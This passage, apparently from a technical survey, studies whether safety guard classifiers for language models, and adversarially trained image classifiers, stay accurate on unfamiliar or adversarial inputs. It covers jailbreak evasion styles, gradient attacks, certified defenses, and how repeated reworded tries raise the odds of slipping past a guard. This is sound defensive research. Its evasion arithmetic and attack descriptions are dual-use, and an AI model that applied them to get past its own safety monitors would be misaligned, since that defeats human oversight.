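| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
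| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard-8B came first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B went from eighth to second, mainly because its accuracy hardly changed. Young does not report a rank correlation between the two accuracy columns, but it is easy to calculate. If d is the difference between a guard's two ranks, the squares of d add up to 108, and Spearman's formula for nine guards gives

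1 − 6 × 108 / (9 × 80) = 0.10.

A correlation of 1 would mean the guards rank in the same order in both columns, and 0 would mean no relation. With only nine guards, a value of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7.

Part of the disorder in the rankings comes from the different mix of attacks and benign prompts in the two sets. About 38% of the public prompts are benign, against 7% of the new ones, so a guard that passed every prompt would be about 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one. LlamaGuard-3-8B comes close to passing everything. Its accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall was low on both sets and may not have fallen. Ranking the guards by recall on the public attacks, instead of by accuracy on the public set, raises the correlation with accuracy on the new prompts to about 0.6.

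The mix does not explain the drop in recall for the three strongest guards. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public attacks but about a third of the new ones, and recall for the other two fell by more than 30 points.

That fall is less certain to hold for unfamiliar attacks in general. The 145 prompts are a small sample, with a margin of error of about eight points, and several categories have only ten prompts each. Young wrote prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges that this may have biased the results.

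Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer who missed a return deadline because of a grandmother's death asks for a refund. It isn't obvious why a guard trained to block requests for weapons or malware should flag either. The annotators agreed closely about the new prompts, but the guards' developers may have had a different policy.

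Young also counted an answer as an error if the software could not read a verdict. On the prompts with a business pretext, the guards were wrong 96.8% of the time but passed only 87.3% of the attacks, and unreadable answers presumably account for the difference. A deployed system could block inputs that produce unreadable answers, and so stop those attacks. The difference was similar for jailbreaks from public collections, so unreadable answers lower the scores on both sets and explain little of the drop between them.

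Young mainly suspects contamination, meaning that test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the guards' training data. A guard could then score well on the public prompts partly by having memorized them. That would fit the results, but Young concedes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style and subject as well as age, so a guard that had never seen the public prompts might still score worse on the new ones. New prompts written to match the public ones in style would be a better test of contamination.

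### Labels that come with the dataset

The public prompts also have label problems. Young took 500 of them from JailbreakHub, a collection of real-world jailbreaks that Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) audited in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They were looking for reusable jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request. Of the 2,674 distinct prompts that JailbreakHub labels as jailbreaks, they found 938 reusable ones, 866 of which contained no harmful request. Many of the prompts that didn't qualify as reusable were long role-play stories, some of which might count as attacks under a broader definition. Piet and colleagues point out that JailbreakHub's creators didn't design it for testing detectors.

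Two guard developers have attributed much of their guards' apparent error to the labels. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers reviewed 1,420 benchmark failures and judged that 77% of the guard's apparent misses were benign prompts wrongly labelled harmful, such as obvious hyperbole, while nearly all of its false alarms were real errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Both teams had an interest in blaming the labels. A review that covers only failures can also only raise the score, because it leaves out inputs where the guard agrees with a wrong label.

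Inputs of that last kind help explain why scores fall on new sources. If the annotators of a dataset label every joke about violence as harmful, a guard trained on that dataset learns to flag such jokes, and the held-out part counts this as correct. On a dataset with a different convention, the same behavior counts as an error. To combine nine safety datasets, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three language models to relabel everything and sent the disputed cases to annotators, because the old labels could not simply be translated into a common scheme.

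The same problem occurs in image classification. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), images that every model gets wrong are disproportionately mislabeled or impossible to classify. An earlier audit of ten test sets found that label errors can change which model ranks higher. At least seven of the ten guards misclassified 291 prompts, which Young singled out as signs of a shared blind spot, but some of those prompts may be mislabeled.

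### New threats in live traffic

Deployed guards receive inputs that no researcher wrote for a test. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Sangfor had trained it on about 200,000 records, including samples from public safety benchmarks. Its F1 was between 0.77 and 0.94 on six general benchmarks. The researchers then built test sets from live traffic for six threats that appeared over the next three months.

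| New threat | F1 of the original guard |
|---|---|
| False claims about which country owns a territory | 0.22 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 0.58 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.61 |
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 0.73 |
| Role-play framing | 0.84 |

Even the 0.84 flatters the guard. It caught 97% of the role-play attacks, but it also flagged 67% of the benign role-play prompts.

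The researchers chose the threats from inputs that the guard had let through, so these low scores don't estimate its performance on live traffic as a whole. Other companies' guards offer a fairer comparison because the researchers didn't choose the threats from those guards' failures. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 0.89 on Aegis, a general benchmark, 0.93 on classical Chinese and 0.21 on the territorial claims. Policy may again be part of the explanation, because Sangfor's harm categories reflect the content rules of the country where it operates, and a guard built for different rules might pass a false territorial claim by design.

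Sangfor retrained its guard after each new threat, and each time the F1 on that threat rose to at least 0.97. This training helped only a little with later threats. A version trained on the other five threats scored only 0.69 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols, up from 0.58 for the original guard.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot prompts from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it weekly on its own verdicts, without new human labels, kept the miss rate to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The dataset probably helped, because about 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 templates, weighted by popularity, so later months can include templates the detector had already been trained on. The researchers also assumed that attackers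 did not know about the detector or adapt to it.

### When held-out accuracy does carry over

The best evidence on the other side comes from image classification. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of image classifiers, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy on held-out images with its accuracy on images from a different source. Accuracy was usually lower on the new source, but it closely tracked held-out accuracy. They tested 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, on a newly collected version of that set. After a transformation that stretches both ends of the accuracy scale, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in the classifiers' new accuracy. The fit was nearly as close for satellite photographs from later years, and somewhat looser for wildlife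 cameras in new locations.

Under shifts like these, the classifier with the best held-out score is also the best, or nearly the best, on the new data. Something similar may be true for text. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that score better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data.

The pattern has exceptions even for images. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumors in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital not in the training data. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on held-out samples had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding simple random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the trend, and the line explained only 44% of the variation.

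Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that higher held-out accuracy can correlate with lower accuracy on new data. This can happen when a dataset has both wrong labels and many irrelevant or shortcut features, as guard benchmarks often do.

Young's guards also differ from Miller's classifiers in ways that would hide any trend. Miller and colleagues mostly compared classifiers trained on the same labeled images, whereas each company trained its guard on its own data under its own policy. Even in Miller's experiments, classifiers first trained on another dataset sometimes followed a different trend. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier benchmark of 18 jailbreak defenses, found that simple baselines could compete with many state-of-the-art defenses on unfamiliar data. A developer choosing among released guards should therefore not expect the ranking on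 a public benchmark to hold on other data.

### Shifts that nobody designed

Leaving out a dataset or collecting new photographs changes the inputs without targeting the classifier's weak points. Fomin states that leave-one-dataset-out testing does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers, and that a classifier with a small gap may still be easy to evade. Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how large the difference can be.

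Represent each input as a point in d dimensions. Attacks scatter around a center μ and benign inputs around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ separates them. In the new data, the centers are α times as far out and the spread is γ times as large. The attack center also moves a distance β in some direction Δ, and the benign center moves just as far the opposite way. The classifier's accuracy on the new data then satisfies

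Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the transformation that stretches the accuracy scale and cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

The first term is the straight line. The second depends on the angle between the shift Δ and θ. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random Δ is almost perpendicular to θ, with a cosine of around 1/√d in size. The second term then nearly vanishes, and classifiers with better held-out accuracy also do better on the new data. But an attacker who knows θ can choose a shift in exactly the opposite direction, which makes the cosine −1.

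For a classifier with a held-out accuracy of 97.7%, Φ⁻¹ is 2. If d is 10,000, α and γ stay at 1, and the centers move by four times the spread in a random direction, the accuracy typically stays between 97.5% and 97.9%. A shift of the same length in the worst direction lowers it to 2.3%.

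## Image classifiers that are accurate and easily fooled

It is easy to find a very bad direction for a real image classifier. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate neural networks misclassified photographs after changes that people could barely see. The altered photographs often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or separate training data.

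A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to small changes, which lets many tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a small color image (32 × 32 pixels, three colors). Each value is between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 in size. An attacker who moves each value by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92. Moving each value by 0.03 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out.

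### Small changes and how to find them

Researchers who study these attacks fix in advance how far the attacker may go. The usual rule limits the change to each pixel value to a small number ε:

A(x) = {x + δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i}.

The change δ is a norm-bounded perturbation, measured here by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of its largest entry. A common limit for CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that Miller and colleagues used, is 8/255, or about 0.03. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

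This rule is convenient because such a small change does not turn a cat into a dog, so the altered image keeps its label without anyone having to check it. But it also excludes many changes that don't affect the label, such as rotating the photograph slightly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe norm bounds as a standard benchmark and add that the right set of alterations depends on the application.

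Goodfellow's group also introduced a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write L(x, y; θ) for the loss of a classifier with weights θ, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct class y a lower probability. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ)).

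For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is the worst allowed change. A neural network is only roughly linear, so the best direction shifts as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y; θ))].

The projection Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

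Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tried to make them assign a randomly chosen wrong label. The one-step attack, FGSM, succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting, while an iterated version succeeded almost every time. A tester who ran only FGSM would have concluded that these classifiers were nearly immune.

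### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed into the standard defense, builds the attack into training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it low on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimize over θ: E[max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

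Training alternates between using PGD to search for a harmful change to each image in a small batch and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists both kinds of accuracy side by side. Its main test is AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255, as of April 2026:

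| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Larger network, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| The same larger network with extra training images, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Top entry, with 300 million synthetic training images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

With standard training, the classifier labels about 95% of the unaltered images correctly, and none after an attack. Accuracy on unaltered images predicts very little about robust accuracy, shown in the second column. One 2020 entry, whose developers had trained it to be robust, has an accuracy of 93.79% on unaltered images, almost the same as the top entry's, but its robust accuracy is 0.26%.

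The figures in the second column are upper limits, because any search for evasions can miss some. One entry had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, and a further attack lowered it to 64.20%.

Certified defenses avoid this uncertainty by proving that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer on a given image. For one small network on the leaderboard, the proofs cover 32.24% of the test images and the best attack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

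### An example in which accuracy ranks classifiers backwards

Making Madry's network robust lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by almost eight points. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which such a trade-off is unavoidable.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1. A weak feature is almost useless alone, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

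Their average is much more useful. It has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it lies on the correct side of zero with probability

Φ(0.03/0.01) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses the average therefore beats one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1. The attacker moves each weak feature by 0.06 away from the correct label, so its mean changes from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier that averages the weak features is then correct with probability Φ(−3), or about 0.1%. The strong feature can shrink from 1 to 0.94 but can't change sign, so the classifier that uses it is still right 95% of the time. A developer who chose between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy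 would pick the one that almost always fails under attack.

A cleverer classifier could not be both highly accurate and robust here. Consider an input labeled +1 whose strong feature is correct. If the attacker shifts its weak features and leaves the strong one alone, the result is statistically identical to an unaltered input labeled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has no way to tell the two apart, so whenever it gets one right it gets the other wrong. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one (95% against 5%). Each percentage point of error on unaltered inputs can therefore buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

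robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (1 − accuracy).

On one data distribution, a classifier with 99% accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the distribution itself.

Ordinary training also leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for the support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, when the weak features have a mean of at least 0.04. With ordinary training, it has an accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that scores 95% on both.

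### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether real photographs resemble this artificial problem. Tsipras and colleagues found some signs that they do. With few training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With more images, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

Su and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 18 classifiers, which date from 2012 to 2017. They measured how large a change the iterated attack needed and fitted the formula

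change needed = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062.

The line gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, which is 56.9% accurate, and 0.011 for NASNet, which is 82.7% accurate. However, Su and colleagues fitted it to only six classifiers, chosen for having the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Some of the others were both inaccurate and fragile, including a small network that was 59.1% accurate and among the easiest to fool. The classifiers were also built for accuracy alone, so the results don't show what happens when developers aim for both accuracy and robustness.

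Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the equivalent of the weak features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · φ(x)] > 0,

so that it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this:

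E[min over allowed δ of y · φ(x + δ)] < 0.

For a weak feature in the artificial problem, the first average is 0.03 and the second is −0.03. For the strong feature, they are 0.90 and 0.84.

To test whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, they built a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the photograph very slightly so that a standard classifier labels it a cat. People still see a dog.
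3. Label the altered photograph "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new classifier on this set and test it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should do no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Its accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers chose the new classes at random. In a second version, they gave all photographs of one class the same wrong label, so that anything visible in the picture suggested the wrong answer. The accuracy was still 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify cats, even though people can't see them.

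Leaving out a dataset can expose the shortcuts that Fomin looked for, but it may not expose non-robust features. These can still predict the label on new, unaltered images, so using them can improve a classifier's score on a test of such images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. To estimate how many attacks exploit such features, they also trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. An altered image that also changes the copies' outputs probably exploits a pattern in the data, while one that affects only the original network probably exploits a flaw specific to that network. At a limit of 1/255, about 64% of the successful attacks had little effect on the copies. At the usual limit of 8/255, only 0.2% had little effect, so nearly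 all the attacks at that limit seem to exploit patterns that the copies share.

This helps an attacker who can't see the target's weights and has to practice on another network. Su and colleagues found that altered images often fooled nearly every network in the same design family but usually worked much less well on other families.

Making a classifier robust doesn't necessarily reduce its accuracy, even when non-robust features are useful, since robust features might be enough to classify every image. In a simple problem described by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that ordinary training misses.

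Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image collections also allow such a classifier. They measured how close the classes are in four collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, which is also the measure used to limit the attacker's changes.

| Images | Attack limit | Smallest distance between classes | Standard training: accuracy / robust accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy / robust accuracy |
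|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.20% / 59.83% | 99.31% / 97.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.81% / 0.00% | 83.51% / 43.51% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.85% / 2.66% | 91.68% / 54.17% |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.47% / 7.89% | 90.33% / 82.25% |

The distances are for training images, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In every collection, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack limit.

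If the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r, a perfect classifier exists. It assigns each image to the nearest class. An altered image is less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the attack can't change the answer.

This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their theorem overlap. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. Real photographs may fit either description, because Yang and colleagues measured only the images in these collections and concede that rarer ones might be closer together. Building their perfect classifier would also require every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample.

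Their own experiments suggest that this is the main obstacle. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout is a standard method that reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised one method's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%.

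Extra data can help even more. The two 2020 results in the RobustBench table come from the same paper and use the same network architecture, but one used additional training images, which raised ordinary accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. Both rose, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. The top entry is only 1.1 points less accurate than the standard classifier, but it is also a much larger network, so this gap understates the accuracy lost by making a classifier robust.

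Attacks still reduce accuracy by a large margin. The top entry loses 20 points, so attacks succeed on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the leading entry falls from 75.22% to 42.66% under attack.

Recent changes to the training method have brought smaller gains than extra data did. Luo and colleagues found that some versions of adversarial training encourage a network to identify objects by their backgrounds. Their method estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the network, and uses that estimate to correct the training target. Without extra data, it reaches 85.92% accuracy and 54.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy is 1.46 points higher than their previous method's.

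On balance, the evidence favors Yang and colleagues' view that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in these datasets comes largely from limited data and training methods. But even if a classifier could be both accurate and robust, it would be of little use to developers until someone knew how to train it. Neither side of the dispute expects training for accuracy alone to produce a robust classifier.

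### Weak spots behind an average

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it does not show how easily an attack can succeed where the classifier is weakest. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tested this by planting weak spots with relabelled training images called canaries. They chose 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all of which a reference network could barely tell from another class, and changed their labels to that class.

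They then ran adversarial training as usual and checked which canaries the network had learned to mislabel. Next, they attacked those canaries within the usual limit of 8/255, trying to make the network return the true label. They repeated the test with MART and TRADES, two variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks on ordinary images | Successful attacks on learned canaries |
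|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's method | 51.31% | 36.82% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 64.29% |

The three networks are within three points of one another in robust accuracy but differ by up to 27 points on the canaries. Changes well below the limit also triggered many of the weak spots. With Madry's method, 61% of the learned canaries returned to their true label at a change of 4/255, half the allowed maximum.

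Jung and Szyller chose images close to a class boundary and gave them wrong labels, and the attack pushed the network back toward an answer that the rest of its training supported. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed on ordinary images. The audit does show that worst cases can differ greatly even when averages are similar, and worst cases matter most when attackers can choose their inputs.

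Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defenses. No attack changed the answer on a canary within the limit that the proofs covered, but those limits were much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. With one of the defenses, the average limit was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

Guards that take images as input have the same weakness. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had full access to four such guards and made them flag harmless pictures in 78% to 84% of attempts. They used changes that people can barely see, and they did not know what text the user would send with the picture.

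## What an error rate implies for an attacker who searches

A classifier's accuracy on images with random noise is a better guide to its robustness than its accuracy on unaltered images, which is a poor one. This is because a classifier that misclassifies noisy images even occasionally usually also misclassifies some image close to the original. For text, distance is harder to define, but an error rate can still help estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed with repeated attempts.

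### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier. Take an image that it classifies correctly and add a random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gets a share μ of these noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half. Write d for the distance from the original image to the nearest error, measured in a straight line (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, or ℓ2 norm). Then

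d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula holds because a linear classifier has a flat boundary, so only the component of the noise perpendicular to that boundary matters. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. It moves the image across the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), and setting this equal to μ gives the formula.

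If σ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. But the noise changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so its total length is typically 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a chosen change less than a twentieth as long as the random changes that the classifier withstands 99% of the time. This gap would not exist in three dimensions, where typical noise would have a length of only 0.17.

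To double the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46 at the same noise level, the developers would have to cut the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes these boundaries. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

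The formula is only a rough guide for any single image. One ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula estimated that the nearest "poodle" error was at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But when the researchers searched for any wrong answer, they found one at 0.024.

### A limit that holds for every classifier

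A related result needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. For any classifier with an error rate of μ in noise, again below one half,

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that, among sets with the same probability under a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest share of points within a given distance of it. For a given error rate, a flat boundary therefore keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as possible.

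With a 1% error rate and σ at 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, but the original image can be much farther away. For example, a classifier that errs only on images more than 5.71 from the original gets about 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and a typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error.

Ford and colleagues measured how close five networks came to this limit, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was already close to the limit, so the networks could hardly have increased it without making fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

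One exception is Madry's adversarially trained network for MNIST, which resists small changes to every pixel but had an accuracy of only 78.2% with noise at σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but makes the network far from linear.

Testing a defense on noisy images can also show that it only appears to work. Several published defenses for ImageNet had looked robust because they deprived attacks of useful gradients. None of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy in noise, and the defenses' developers could have checked this without designing an attack.

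### The same number as a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use accuracy in noise to prove that a classifier is robust. Their method takes an existing classifier f and builds a new one, g, which returns whichever class f most often assigns to noisy copies of the input. If f assigns that class with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change shorter than

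R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. With σ at 0.1 and p at 99%, R is 0.23, exactly the distance in the earlier example.

The number 0.23 is an upper limit in the isoperimetric result and a guaranteed minimum in the smoothing result because the two results concern different classifiers. The isoperimetric limit applies to f, which fails as soon as an attacker reaches a single error. The smoothed classifier g fails only if the attacker moves the image to a place where f no longer gives the original answer for most noisy copies. For a given p, a flat boundary puts f's errors as far as possible from the noisy copies, but it also lets the attacker change g's answer with the shortest move, which has length R.

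The guarantee holds only if the developer deploys g, which classifies many noisy copies of every input. Deploying f gives no guarantee, even if f was 99% accurate on noisy inputs. The guarantee also covers only changes smaller than R by this measure of distance, which excludes changes such as rotating a photograph or rewording a sentence.

These were the results on ImageNet in 2019:

| Guaranteed radius | Images classified correctly with that guarantee | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images |
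|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by 255, the full range, or 1,000 values by 8 each. More noise allows larger guarantees but makes images harder to recognize, so accuracy on unaltered images also falls.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Even if f classifies all 100,000 copies correctly, this procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ.

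### Why errors on clean data do not enter the formulas

Both formulas use the error rate on noisy copies of one image. Held-out error is an average over unaltered images, and a classifier could classify all of them correctly while misclassifying 1% of the noisy copies of each.

A classifier that is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs can be less accurate on noisy ones. On unaltered images, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested was more accurate than Madry's adversarially trained one. With speckle noise, the ordinary network's accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 81.8% for Madry's.

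Errors on unaltered data also tend to occur in different places from the errors that attackers find. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this with an artificial task in which a program can generate any number of correctly labeled images. The program draws a curve from a list of numbers, and the classifier decides whether the curve crosses itself. They estimated how close each image was to the true boundary between the classes by estimating how much the numbers would have to change before the correct answer changed.

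The researchers trained a network on 66 million of these images, and it classified 98.75% of the test images correctly. Of the images it got wrong, 53% were within the smallest measured distance from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. Many of these were also hard for people because the crossing was difficult to spot.

An attack that changed the pixels by a barely visible amount (an ℓ2 distance of 0.15) cut the network's accuracy to 12.86%. The attack could make the network misclassify almost any image, however easy, and the errors were not concentrated near the true boundary.

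The researchers then restricted the attacker to changing the numbers behind the curve, so that the program could have drawn every altered image. The most effective attack of this kind left accuracy at 94.8%. Nearly all the errors from the pixel attack were therefore on images that the program would never produce.

Adding noise to the training images put many such images into the training data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary, as ordinary errors are. Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise to protect classifiers of real photographs nearly as well, because there is less training data for photographs, their labels are ambiguous and they usually have more pixels. When they doubled the height and width of their own images, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 99.59%, but the network trained without noise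 became easier to attack by changing pixels.

If text guards behave similarly, a developer who reads a guard's held-out misses may see mainly borderline prompts, even if the guard would also miss obvious attacks in some wordings.

### Trying again

An attacker doesn't have to know where the nearest error is. If a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, random noise will produce an error about once in 100 tries. The same reasoning works for a text guard if each try is a random rewording of the attack. Suppose the guard passes a share m of the rewordings, and the tries are independent. Then

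P(at least one of k tries gets through) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

If a guard misses 5% of attacks, the probability that at least one of 20 independent tries gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The example guard from the first section, with a recall of 95% and an F1 of 0.97, would therefore stop only about a third of attackers who try 20 times.

Rewording a blocked prompt matters because a guard that always gives the same text the same score will block an unchanged copy every time.

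The calculation also assumes that every attack has the same miss rate. Suppose instead that the guard passes 10% of the rewordings of half the attacks and none of the rewordings of the other half. The average miss rate is still 5%, but 20 tries now succeed for only 44% of the attacks:

½ × (1 − 0.9²⁰) + ½ × 0 = 0.44.

These are four ways in which an average miss rate of 5% could arise:

| Miss rates of individual attacks | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
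|---|---|---|---|---|
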